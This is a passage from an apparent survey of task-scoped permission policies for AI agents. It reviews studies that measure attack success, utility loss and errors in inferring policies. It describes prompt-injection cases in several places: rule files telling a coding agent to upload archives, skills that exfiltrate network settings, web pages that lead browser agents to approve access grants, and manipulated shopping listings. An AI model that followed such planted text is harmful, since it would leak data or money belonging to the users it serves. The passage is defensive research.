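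Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of an undefended GPT-4o agent and noted which calls the audit would have stopped. He tested the parts one at a time on 76 tasks that he hadn't used to design the system. The audit blocks calls to tools that are outside the plan or out of order, but only flags calls for review when their arguments break a condition.

| Policy | Attack success | Ordinary tasks with a blocked call | Ordinary tasks with a blocked or flagged call |
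|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 0% | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| List and argument conditions | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| List and ordering | 7.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Full audit | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |

The list of tools provides most of the protection. Adding ordering to the list and conditions isn't worth it, because it lowers attack success by only about 2 points and nearly doubles the share of tasks with a blocked call.

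Argument conditions appear to lose no tasks in the third column, but that column ignores flags, while the attack success rate counts a flagged call as stopped. Both figures can be true at once only if a reviewer rejects every harmful flagged call and approves every harmless one. Shavit tried a reasoning model as the reviewer, showing it the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool outputs. It approved 23 of 73 harmless flagged calls and 1 of 238 malicious ones, so it preserved nearly all the security but left most of the false alarms in place.

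Exempting tools that only look up the user's own data was simpler and helped more. Shavit sorted the benchmark's 69 tools by hand and exempted the 44 that do this. The list with argument conditions then blocked a call in 8.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 16.2%, and attack success stayed at 4.3%. An attack counts as successful here if the audit missed the first malicious call that changed something or reached the outside world. An injected email search does no damage by itself, and the audit still checks the call that would send the results away. Fetching a web page can't safely be exempted, because the address can carry stolen data. When Shavit exempted it from the full audit, attack success rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

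### Recorded runs against live ones

Replaying a recorded run takes little compute and is repeatable, but the recorded agent can't react when a call is refused. A live agent might carry on with the user's task or try another way to do what the attacker asked. An attacker who expected the policy might also have written the planted text to make the agent use a permitted tool. Replay leaves out all of this, so the 2.0% is probably too low.

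Replay underestimates utility, however, because it counts a task as failed as soon as the audit stops a call. The live tool filter and Shavit's list of allowed tools are nearly the same defense, yet the agent completed 69.7% of tasks in live runs with the filter, while the replay estimate for the list is 60.1%. Different models wrote the two lists, which may explain some of the gap.

Joos and Pradel's live runs show how well an agent can recover from refused tool calls. AgentSpec, one of the systems they tested, uses fixed rules, including one that refuses any use of Python, and it made 25.9% of ordinary tool calls fail. The agent still solved 63.5% of the tasks, compared with 71.5% without a defense, often by submitting code it hadn't tested. A replay would have counted nearly every task as failed if calls failed independently at the 25.9% rate, because a task with ten calls would then have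 at least one refusal 95% of the time.

The full audit's true utility is therefore probably between the estimated 42% and the undefended agent's 67%. That range is too wide to tell whether the audit is a better choice than the tool filter, and Shavit doesn't claim that it is.

### The value of a correct policy

A policy can perform poorly because enforcement is weak or because the model inferred the wrong rules. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested enforcement alone by supplying the correct rules by hand.

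The experiment has 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. For each one, a reviewed record lists the actions the task permits and the resources they may touch. A model receives the task, fetches content containing a planted instruction, and makes its next request. Software then submits that same request to four versions of the service. One accepts a broad credential that allows any action, and the other three accept only what the record lists. Reusing the request keeps chance differences between model runs, such as a deletion in one and a harmless read in another, from affecting the comparison.

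Five small open models each ran every scenario ten times. Under the broad credential, the service carried out a harmful action in 8.9% of valid decisions for the most resistant model and 37.8% for the least resistant. All three scoped versions reduced this rate to zero without refusing any permitted request. The models made the same requests under every credential, so they were just as gullible under the scoped ones. They requested 2,054 actions outside the task. The broad credential let 1,649 of these take effect, and the rest failed for unrelated reasons.

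Hagverdiyev points out that a correct list and working enforcement should produce zero. The experiment doesn't show that the agent still does its job, because it checks whether the model's next step after a refusal is safe and doesn't score the final answer. A small extension on six AgentDojo tasks did score the answers. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with scoped ones. The agent did poorly in both cases, completing 5 tasks with broad permissions and 6 with scoped ones.

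Other tests with human-written rules gave similar results. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared its own system with Progent on AgentDojo, using manual policies and the same model for both. Neither system let any attack through. Progent had slightly higher utility under attack, with 59.7% versus 58.8% in banking and 88.5% versus 86.7% in the office workspace. Human-checked policies also reduced attack success to zero in the CoDA tests. On these benchmarks, the choice of enforcer seems to matter little once someone supplies good rules.

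### The difficulty of inferring one

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures only how well permissions are inferred from requests, with no agent and no attacks. It uses 600 invented requests from staff in six departments of a fictional company. Each request is labeled with the smallest set of permissions it needs, out of 15 such as reading the database or sending email outside the company.

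Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model that a company can run on its own machines, on 500 of the requests. On the other 100, the model withheld at least one needed permission from 21% of tasks and granted at least one unneeded permission to 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples and no training, withheld a needed permission from 11% and granted an unneeded one to 42%. Haiku therefore blocks fewer tasks but leaves more for an attacker to misuse.

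Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for a system that could block tasks in a real company. It had to withhold needed permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks, and its precision, averaged over the permissions, had to reach 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings tried.

The study's main result is that the system removes 84.4% of the "attack surface". The study weights each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions scores 31 points. Limits set by department reduce this to an average of 22.35 points per task, and adding RoBERTa-large reduces it to 4.85.

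By this measure, a system that granted nothing would score 100%, because wrongly removed permissions count as gains. Still, at the setting Noyan recommends, unneeded permissions make up only about 0.5 points per task, so nearly all the remaining access is access the task requires. With the department limits in place, however, 23% of tasks lack something they need. In those cases the agent would fail or have to ask the user, and it will probably find a missing credential harder to work around than a refused command.

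Noyan also tried fixed rules against risky combinations, such as database access together with outside web requests. They had no further effect once the model had chosen the permissions. Applied to the department limits alone, they cut 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk points in three departments and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. These rules ignore the request, so their results are fairly good evidence for fitting permissions to it.

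All 600 requests were legitimate, so these results don't show what happens when an attacker has influenced the task description. Noyan calls trust in the model that reads the task description the strongest assumption in the design.

### When the undefended agent already resists

A policy can prevent only the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and on AgentDojo fewer attacks succeed with each generation of models. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran two current models on 20 banking cases each, and no attack succeeded against either one, even without a defense. A strict list of allowed payees cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate payment to someone new. The models still made seven calls that the attacker had asked for, which the system blocked.

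One can put the trade-off as a ratio. Let U₀ and U₁ be the share of ordinary tasks completed without and with the policy, A₀ and A₁ the attack success rates, and p the share of tasks that meet an attack. Then

tasks lost per attack stopped = (U₀ − U₁) / (p × (A₀ − A₁))

In the AgentDyn results, the number of tasks DRIFT loses for each attack it stops varies widely. With GPT-4o, DRIFT lowered task completion by 23.3 percentage points and attack success by 37.0, or about 0.6 tasks lost per attack stopped if every task meets an attack. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the drops were 43.3 and 0.7 points, or about 62 tasks per attack. If only one task in 100 meets an attack, the ratios rise to 63 and about 6,200. The last figure is very rough because 0.7 points is only about four attacks out of 560. Even so, some users would accept 63 failed requests to keep one inbox private, while hardly anyone would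 accept thousands.

Joos and Pradel's tests don't fit this trend, since nearly every attack worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, which is also a current model. A model can learn to distrust a suspicious sentence in an email, but it can't see what a tool's code does, and a command in the task description looks like part of the user's own request. Low baselines on AgentDojo show resistance to one kind of attack, and agents that install tools and run downloaded code need protection against other kinds too.

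### Attackers who know the defense

Even for planted text, a low attack success rate may reflect a weak attack. Ma and colleagues tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model that resisted more than 90% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks with no defense. Adding PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, brought the success rate to zero but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. When their program then rewrote the attacks against the filtered agent, the success rate rose to 8.2% overall and 13.2% in banking, more than the fixed attacks had achieved with no filter.

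This result doesn't carry over directly to permission policies, because they don't try to recognize attacks as PIGuard does, and Progent did hold up against the same program. Shavit didn't test attackers who adapt to the audit or to its reviewing model. That model sees each call's arguments, which may include the attacker's words, copied in by the agent. Its good results therefore apply only to attackers who weren't trying to influence it.

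### Extra model calls and delay

The delay depends mainly on how often a model makes a decision. Shavit's audit calls a model once per task, which takes a median of 3.6 seconds, and the code that checks each tool call takes about six millionths of a second. Every flagged call that goes to the reviewing model adds another 3.6 seconds. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, requests took about 2 milliseconds with a broad or a scoped credential, and 14 to 24 milliseconds when a separate policy program made the decision.

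AgentBouncer has to check far more operations, an average of 28,167 per bug fix. Preset rules and stored decisions handle all but about eight of them. Joos and Pradel estimate that asking the model about every operation would take 25.5 hours and cost $13 per task. With the rules and stored decisions, AgentBouncer lengthens a task from 60 to 108 seconds and adds about a third of a cent to its cost. The delay matters little for an agent that fixes bugs overnight, but a person waiting for the answer would notice it.

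Pincer has no such shortcuts yet, so an agent that needs five files has to stop five times. Rathee and colleagues also suggest approving the files for familiar tasks in advance, which would make Pincer faster but more like the upfront policies it improves on.

### How far the samples can be trusted

In Shavit's live pilot, GPT-5.2 followed none of 20 planted instructions. That sounds like safety, but the sample is tiny. If the true success rate were p and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no success in 20 would be (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

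p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

so a true rate of almost 14% could still produce such a result one time in 20. To push that limit below 1%, Shavit would have needed about 300 runs without a success.

Larger samples also carry less information than their size suggests. The 76 tasks in Shavit's comparison gave 492 attacked runs, of which 225 succeeded against the undefended agent. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval around 45.7% would be

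45.7% ± 1.96 × √(0.457 × 0.543 / 492) = 45.7% ± 4.4 points

or about 41% to 50%. But attacks on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. When Shavit resampled whole tasks, the interval was 37.6% to 53.2%, nearly twice as wide.

By the same method, the tool filter's 6.5% could be anything from 4.0% to 9.3%, and the 9.6% for the list of allowed tools could be anything from 5.9% to 13.5%, so the test can't show which is lower. The full audit's interval, 0.7% to 3.6%, is entirely below the filter's. Utility is even less certain. The agent completed 53 of the 76 tasks with the filter (interval 59% to 80%) and 51 without it (57% to 78%), so utility described as "unchanged" could have fallen by several points.

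Joos and Pradel's results include a direct measure of this noise. One of their defenses uses Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to check only the opening prompt. It blocked none of the prompts without an attack, so it did not affect those runs, yet the agent solved 75.3% of the tasks with it and 71.5% without it. That gain of 3.8 points must be due to chance. On the same tasks, AgentBouncer's gain of 1.5 points is smaller, and DRIFT's loss of 4.4 points is hardly larger.

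## How often is an inferred policy wrong, and how can anyone tell?

Attack success and utility measure an agent working under a policy, so they give only indirect evidence about the policy. If a policy wrongly allows payments to anyone, the error won't show up unless a test attack tries to move money. A policy that leaves out a tool may go unnoticed if the agent finds another way to finish. To find out how often the rules are wrong, researchers have to compare them with what the task needs.

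### Two errors

A policy is too narrow if it lacks a permission the task needs, and too broad if it grants one the task doesn't need. A policy can be both at once. For example, if the task is to summarize email and post the summary to Slack, a policy that allows reading and sending email but not posting to Slack is too narrow because the agent can't post the summary, and too broad because the agent doesn't need to send email.

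An over-narrow policy is usually easy to notice because the enforcer refuses a call and the task stalls, while an over-broad one causes no trouble until an attacker or a mistaken agent uses the extra permission. People who maintain policies will therefore hear mostly about the narrow ones, and each fix will make the rules a little broader.

### Where the errors come from

Some requests are ambiguous. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes "triage these tickets" as a goal with no limit that software could check. Triage might mean only sorting the tickets by urgency, or it might include replying to customers and closing duplicates. Whether the agent should have permission to close tickets depends on which the user meant.

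Other requests are precise but depend on data the agent hasn't read yet. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) uses the request "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". No fixed permission is right for this request. If the policy-writing model caps the transfer at $1,000 and the balance turns out to be $6,000, the enforcer blocks the correct transfer of $1,500. If the model sets no cap, the agent could move the whole balance. A rule could tie the amount to the balance the agent looks up, but only if the policy language can refer to earlier results.

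Users also have habits they don't mention. Someone who always copies a colleague on replies to clients may write "Reply to Omar", and a policy that allows only Omar as a recipient would block the copy. Past behavior could supply the missing rule, but it can go out of date. Wu and colleagues, who tried to predict users' permission choices, found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes.

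The model writing the policy can misread what a tool is for. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) discusses a request to list a company's search services under the cloud subscription "Contoso-Prod-Sub". The task needs `search-service-list`, but an agent might also ask for `subscription-list`. The model could easily grant both because the request mentions a subscription, although the user has already named it. Tool authors can also cause such mistakes deliberately, as with the look-alike tools that got past Progent.

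Finally, the model may understand the task and still write a bad pattern. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a rule that should let developers read project files. The model writes `project-*` where `project-data/*` was correct, so the rule would also cover a resource called `project-payroll`.

Such slips are common even when the instructions are clear. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a language model mistranslated 62.5% of the rules that forbid something when it converted written access rules into Rego, a policy language, in a single attempt. In some of these, the code set the default answer to "no" but contained no rule prohibiting the action. The model also left out the ownership condition in 60% of the rules that had one, and the status condition in 44%. In one kind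 of error, "the assigned nurse" became any nurse. Syntax checks and compilers don't catch these errors because the code is valid and only its meaning is wrong.

### How errors add up over a task

Even a high recall, like AutoCog's, shrinks quickly when a task needs several permissions. If a model infers each one independently with probability r, the chance that it infers all n is

P(all n) = rⁿ

If a model finds each permission a task needs 97% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all of them for about 86% of tasks that need five, so about one task in seven lacks at least one. For tasks that need ten, the figure falls to 74%. To find every permission for 95% of five-permission tasks, the model would have to find each one about 99% of the time.

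El Helou and colleagues measured how recall changes as tasks need more tools. They built a data set, ASTRA, from 12 public tool servers with 10 to 90 tools each. For each task, they picked one, two or three tools from the same server, then had GPT-4o write a realistic request that would need those tools without asking for them directly. The correct tools for each request are therefore known, provided that GPT-4o wrote a task that needs exactly those tools.

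In the test, a second instance of GPT-4o judged whether each requested tool suited the task, one tool at a time, from the task and the tool's name and description. Some of the requested tools were correct, and the incorrect ones came from the same server or an unrelated one. The last column gives the result on Toucan, a larger public data set of tasks that use tools.

| Tools the task needs | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Recall on Toucan |
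|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| Two | 86% | 89% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 72% | 81% | 57% | 86% |

When the researchers combined the decisions for each three-tool task, the rate of under-scoping (their term for over-narrow permissions) reached 78%. The formula gives a similar rate, since 0.57³ is about 0.19, which would leave 81% of tasks short of a tool. But the formula is too optimistic if r is assumed to stay constant as tasks need more tools. With the 99% recall from one-tool tasks, it gives about 97% of three-tool tasks keeping every tool they need.

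Recall probably fell because the model judged each tool alone, and a tool that does a third of the job can look unsuitable for the whole job. The wording of the request matters too, since many Toucan tasks read like a list of actions that each match one tool, while ASTRA's requests leave more to infer. Requests to a personal assistant are probably more like ASTRA's.

The model also approved a larger share of the unneeded tools when tasks required more tools. Calculated from the table, the share was about 7% for one-tool tasks and 13% for three-tool tasks.

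### Granting more to miss less

A system can miss fewer needed permissions if it grants extra ones. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) measured this trade-off on ASTRA, with 1,217 tools to choose from. It first used GPT-oss-120B, a language model, to pick the relevant services and then the exact permissions. The model granted everything the task needed in 37.4% of requests, and nothing the task needed in 53.0%. It may often have picked the wrong service in the first step.

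Their own method uses a small model trained to place requests and tool descriptions close together when they match. It grants the closest tools up to a fixed limit, and stops earlier if the next tool is a much worse match.

| Most tools it may grant | Requests with every needed tool | Share of granted tools that were unneeded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 5 | 80.7% | 57.7% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
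| 20 | 93.9% | 86.9% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

No request in the test needs more than three tools, so a limit of ten mostly adds tools the request doesn't need. Veski and colleagues correctly report that their method removes 99.5% of unnecessary privileges, but at a limit of ten, the remaining 0.47% is about six tools, or three quarters of what the agent receives.

Six spare tools out of 1,217 is a large improvement, but which tools they are matters more than how many, since a single payment tool can do harm even if six lookup tools may not. Veski and colleagues expect agents to drop spare permissions as they pass work to one another, but a fooled agent, which the limits are meant to guard against, may not do so.

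### Taking a permission away and running the task again

One way to test whether a task needs a permission is to remove the permission and see whether the agent can still do the task. This is more direct than relying on ASTRA or human labels, neither of which proves that the permission is needed. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the rule files that coding agents read to learn how a project works. An attacker who can edit one of these files can add their own instructions.

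In an example used to illustrate the Aletheia system, a developer asks an agent to rename the function `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total`. The project's rule file contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside computer first.

1. A language model translates the rule file into separate permissions. Here they are reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the outside computer.
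2. The agent does the task in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that allows all three.
3. The agent starts again from the original files, with one permission missing. The rule file still tells it to upload the archive. Aletheia repeats this for each permission, so three permissions take four runs.
4. After each run, the same functional tests check whether the renamed function exists and still gives the right totals.

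Aletheia classifies a permission as unnecessary if the code passes the tests both with and without it, and if removing it reduced the agent's access. The second condition matters because permissions overlap. If the agent can still read the whole folder containing the archive, removing its permission to read the archive changes nothing, so a successful run doesn't show whether that permission was needed.

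Aletheia found at least one unnecessary permission in all 314 rule files that contained attacks, and in 3 of 85 benign ones (3.5%). These are shares of files, not of permissions. The attack files came from an existing collection of injected instructions, and people had checked 80 of the benign files by hand, so the researchers knew which files should be flagged. The test took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents per benign file.

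However, the test used the same renaming task for all 399 files. A legitimate rule about publishing releases would also require access that renaming a function doesn't need. The false alarm rate may be low because most benign files required only access that the sandbox already allowed. Failed runs could also lower the rate, since Aletheia raises an alarm only when the agent succeeds both times.

Removing permissions one at a time can't produce a smallest policy, because an agent with two editing tools that needs only one can lose either but not both. A failed run also doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan.

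Sometimes two policies for the same task happen to show that one grants more access than necessary. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) compares how a model delegates a task to other agents before and after training. The task was to check a reported boundary change against satellite images. After training, the model gave each agent fewer tools and folders and the task still succeeded, so the extra access was unnecessary, at least in that one case.

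### The same test on 68,312 skills

A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do, and anyone can publish one. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a real skill that tracks periods of focused work. When a user asks for last week's chart, the skill also tells the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram and collect the computer's network settings and command history.

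SkillScope maps the actions a skill can cause, and a language model picks out those that don't seem to fit the skill's stated purpose. The model then writes user requests that should lead to each suspicious action. An agent carries out each request twice, once normally and once with the action removed or made to do nothing. A model compares the two runs to decide whether the second still met the user's goal. SkillScope counts an action as excessive if the task succeeds without it or if the request didn't authorize it.

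SkillScope confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 published skills (9.6%). Before the test runs, it marked 11,588 of 77,190 individual actions (15%) as suspicious. Of the 16,743 requests it generated, 7,033 (42%) led to an excessive action. Ordinary requests would presumably do so much less often, since SkillScope writes requests only to reach suspicious actions.

The researchers tested SkillScope on 200 hand-labeled skills, half of which contained excessive actions. It found 95 of the 100 skills with excessive actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. The researchers also inspected 300 of the skills it had flagged in the full collection and judged about 94% of the findings correct.

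The results of these two checks are hard to reconcile. If SkillScope had wrongly flagged 6% of the clean skills in the full collection, it would have produced at least 3,700 false alarms, more than half of its 6,590 findings. The clean skills in the labeled set may have been unusually hard to judge, or the later inspection may have been too lenient.

SkillScope's results support running the task instead of asking a model whether an action is necessary. When the researchers replaced the paired runs with a model that judged necessity without seeing any run, false alarms on the 200 skills rose from 6 to 25, and missed skills rose from 5 to 18.

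Both systems examine permissions that somebody else requested, but the same method could test a policy-writing model. AgentDojo already checks automatically whether each task succeeded, so researchers could remove one rule at a time and count the rules that a task succeeds without. This would be much harder on a live request, because the agent would have to repeat actions, such as emailing a client, to find out which permissions it needed.

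### Looking for gaps with a solver

A developer can also check the rules themselves before any agent uses them. In ActGov (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), most rules are general ones that a model writes before deployment. A separate layer limits each request to the tools and resources it needs.

1. A language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, examples of ordinary tasks and records of earlier failures. The rules can refer only to a fixed list of facts, each with a few possible values. One such fact is whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted text.
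2. The solver Z3 searches every combination of values for a case that the rules would allow but a safety requirement forbids.
3. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Once it finds none, an administrator reviews the rules and the system freezes them.

Suppose a requirement forbids payments to a payee whose account number came from untrusted text, but a draft rule allows any payment during an invoice task. The solver would find the case in which an invoice email supplies the account number, and the model would have to revise the rule to forbid that payment.

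The solver can find only gaps that violate a written requirement, so it won't flag a rule that exposes payroll data unless someone has written a requirement about that data. It also assumes that the facts are correct, but in use a model infers some of them from text that may contain an attack. And because the requirements describe only what the rules must prevent, the solver doesn't detect rules that are too narrow.

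The table gives results on AgentDyn, with DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the agent under every set of rules.

| How ActGov's rules came about | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.5 wrote them over ten rounds, with human review | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro wrote them over five rounds, no review | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| Two other models wrote them over five rounds, no review | 28.3% and 31.7% | 0.4–0.7% |
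| Rules built for AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |

All the rule sets stop nearly every attack, but they let the agent complete from 10% to 60% of tasks, depending on the rule set. The table can't show how much the human review helped, because the reviewed rules also came from a different model, with more rounds and more examples.

The 60% may also overstate how well ActGov works. The researchers split the pairs of user tasks and attacks into training and test halves. But the completion rates reported on AgentDyn correspond to whole numbers of user tasks out of all 60, so the model had probably seen many of those tasks while writing the rules. That would help explain why the rules built for AgentDojo did so badly.

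### Whether users notice a bad policy

An administrator has to review ActGov's general rules only once. No administrator reviews a policy written for a single request, so the user would have to check a new policy each time. No published experiment seems to have measured how many known errors ordinary users catch in generated policies.

The closest evidence comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the study of 113 people in which self-written rules let through the most overreach. None of the participants had a professional software background. They first judged two example actions in each of four categories, and the rule-writing group then set each category to "allow", "ask" or "never".

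That group had written its own rules in plain language, right after seeing examples. People would presumably understand a rule written by a model less well, particularly when the written reason doesn't match the pattern, as in Conseca's example policy.

Users might judge a policy better from concrete cases than from rules. A solver like Progent's can already find a call that a new policy allows and an old one doesn't, so software could tell the user, "This policy would also let the agent email anyone at work.com." A person can judge that sentence without reading a regular expression, though it covers only the case the software picks.

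A user who notices an error may have no way to correct it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they have granted, although most of the commercial agents it examined do.

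## Which attacks succeed within correctly inferred permissions?

Suppose the policy-writing model makes no mistakes, so the policy allows every call the task needs and nothing else. An attacker can then do harm only through those calls, but at least five kinds of attack can still work.

### When the task and the attack need the same tool

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent needs the payment tool to pay a user's bill, and an attacker needs the same tool to steal from the account. Debenedetti and colleagues report this kind of overlap in 17% of their test cases, or about 107 of 629. Even a perfect tool filter could not block these attacks.

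A rule that restricts the recipient stops most such attacks. If the policy allows payment only to the account given in the bill, an instruction planted in a transaction note can't redirect the money. In the CoDA tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, human-checked rules stopped every attack.

If a user asks an agent to pay a bill that an attacker wrote, the agent pays the attacker's account, and the policy allows it because the user asked the agent to pay what the bill says. A company can restrict payments to approved payees, but a strict list also blocks legitimate payments to someone new, as in the *aiAuthZ* test. Asking the user to confirm only new payees would be less disruptive, but it helps only if the user checks the account number against something other than the bill.

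### Tracing how an argument got its value

*APEX* (2026) explains what earlier checks miss and describes a system of the same name that narrows this gap. Some defenses block a call if something the agent read seems to have caused it. But an agent that has to pay Alice without knowing her account number must read the number somewhere, so a legitimate payment looks the same as an attack. Policies such as Progent's restrict the values an argument may take, but they don't specify which part of a tool's result the value must come from, so an attacker's text returned by a permitted source can fill a permitted argument.

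Labels on data, such as those FIDES uses, can get lost when a model summarizes or rephrases the text. Keeping untrusted data away from the planning model avoids that problem, but rules out tasks whose next step depends on the data. Other defenses plant decoys that an honest agent has no reason to touch. Touching one is suspicious, but it doesn't break any rule about what the user authorized.

APEX works in three steps.

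1. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model turns the request into a contract. The contract lists the allowed actions and, for each argument, the source and calculation its value must come from.
2. When the agent proposes an action, APEX traces each argument back through the contract and the recorded tool results. It refuses the action if it can't justify a proposed value in this way.
3. APEX also replaces some untrusted text with random tokens, in places where an honest run would never pass them on. If a token turns up in a proposed action, the agent has used information the task didn't call for, and APEX refuses.

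Suppose a user asks the agent to email the finance office the account number of the supplier with the largest invoice. If planted text leads the agent to include other suppliers' numbers, a rule that checks only the recipient would allow the email. APEX would refuse it, because those numbers come from rows that the calculation didn't select.

The table gives results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both the agent and the defender. Each cell shows ordinary tasks completed, then attack success.

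| Defense | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7%, 17.0% | 88.2%, 59.8% |
| Tool filter | 21.6%, 0.2% | 47.1%, 15.3% |
| CaMeL | 76.3%, 1.1% | 88.2%, 13.8% |
| Progent | 87.6%, 0.6% | 52.9%, 14.3% |
| APEX | 86.6%, 0% | 90.2%, 0% |

On AgentDojo, APEX stopped only four more attacks than Progent and completed one fewer ordinary task. Its lead on Agent Security Bench is large, but a correct list of tools would also have stopped the attacks there, and removing APEX's random tokens didn't change the result. On MCPTox, where attackers poison the tools, removing the tokens let 6.5% of attacks through, so the tokens seem to matter more when an attack looks like part of the task.

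Like other policies fixed in advance, APEX's contract can't cover a request such as "Execute the TODOs in this email". APEX also uses extra model calls to place the tokens and to replan after a refusal. It wouldn't stop the forged bill, since the account number would come from the right field.

### A click that grants access

A browser agent works in the user's signed-in session, so a site can't tell the agent's clicks from the user's. Hossen (2026) tested the consequences with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in two situations in *The Agent Clicks Approve*.

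In one attack, the user asked only for a summary of a page. Text on the page presented approving an outside app's access request as part of the work, and the agent approved it on the consent screen. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any setup tasks listed in a guide. The guide included an attacker's web address, and the agent registered it to receive the account's billing events.

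Without a defense, the agents did this in all 73 attack runs. When a harmless note replaced the planted one, no agent sent such a request in 92 runs. Even when Hossen instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorize a grant, 7 of 10 attacks succeeded.

Hossen then moved the check to the service that receives the request. Before the agent starts, software identifies the grants that the user's request names, either by app and account or by web address, and the service refuses any others. The agents still sent the attacker's request in all 70 attack runs with this check, and the service refused every one. It accepted the grant in all 73 runs where the user had named it.

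A request for a summary authorizes no grants of access, so a rule derived from the task would have caught the approval in the summary task. The rule has to cover grants specifically, because a policy that only lists the browser's tools would allow the approval as just another click. It also has to specify the account. When the user named one account and the page asked for access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account in 5 of 5 runs, and a rule naming only the app would have allowed this.

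The setup task is harder to judge because the user did ask for setup work, so a policy-writing model could reasonably allow a registration at whatever address the guide gives. Hossen's rule blocks the registration because the user didn't name the address, and it would block an address from a legitimate guide for the same reason. The user would then have to repeat the request with the address included. Hossen didn't measure how often that would happen.

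The software that read the requests recognized only the fixed wordings of the two tasks that named a grant, and treated every other request as authorizing nothing. The results show that the check works when the rule is right, but they don't show that a model can derive the rule from ordinary requests. A real service would also need a way to identify when an agent is using the session, and would need to receive the rule through a channel that web pages can't write to.

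### Choosing among allowed options

A shopping agent has to be able to buy any product that fits the request, so the policy can't determine which one it buys. Isolating untrusted text doesn't solve this. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a hotel listing could still lead the agent to recommend that hotel, even if the listing never reached the model that plans the agent's actions.

Sellers may not need hidden instructions at all. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much one sentence in a listing is worth. They showed a model two products matched on price, rating and specifications, added a sentence such as a best-seller claim to one of them, and asked which the model would recommend. They then raised the price of that product until the model chose it only half the time. With S(g) as the share of trials in which the model picks the product when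 it costs a fraction g more, the sentence's price-equivalent is

PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

The experiment consisted of 113,472 trials on seven models. Six of the sentences each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, so they looked equally strong, but the price difference each could offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $100 pair of headphones, the strongest could offset a difference of about $21.

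Some of this influence is reasonable, since a product's popularity is useful information if the claim is true. But rewording the same fact also worked. Describing one product by the share of buyers who keep it and its rival by the share who return it had one of the largest effects, measured as an equivalent price difference.

Agents can also favor a seller without any effort on the seller's part. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 agent models that searched for items such as products and hotels. When an item met one fewer requirement than the alternative but came from a source the model preferred, the agent picked it about two-thirds of the time. When the worse item came from the less preferred source, the agent almost never picked it. Relabeling an item with a preferred source made the agent more likely to pick it.

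Deliberate manipulation can cost the user more. In *AgentLAB* (2026), planted sales claims led shopping agents to choose options two to three times as expensive, although the user's request hadn't changed. In one run, the agent chose a $49.99 item after seeing one for $13.71. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which simulates a market of agents, found that manipulative business descriptions worked on GPT-4o and some smaller open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them. A model that resists crude manipulation may still be swayed by ordinary marketing, which it has little reason to treat as an attack.

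A data-flow rule that untrusted text must not influence a purchase would forbid every purchase, because sellers write all the listings. A policy can enforce limits that the user states, and a $20 cap would have blocked the $49.99 choice, but many requests don't state any limits.

The best general defense is probably for the agent to ask before buying and to show its chosen product next to the cheapest one that meets the request, though the user then has to do some of the comparing they wanted the agent to do. Song and colleagues found that giving the agent missing information about the items, or a prompt that counters its assumptions about sources, reduced the preference without involving the user.

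### Harm in permitted text

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't address attacks that change only what the agent writes. *APEX* leaves out a similar case, in which the user asks for a reply to an email and the attacker influences only the reply's content. The user asked for the action, the recipient is correct, and the text draws on the email thread, as it should.

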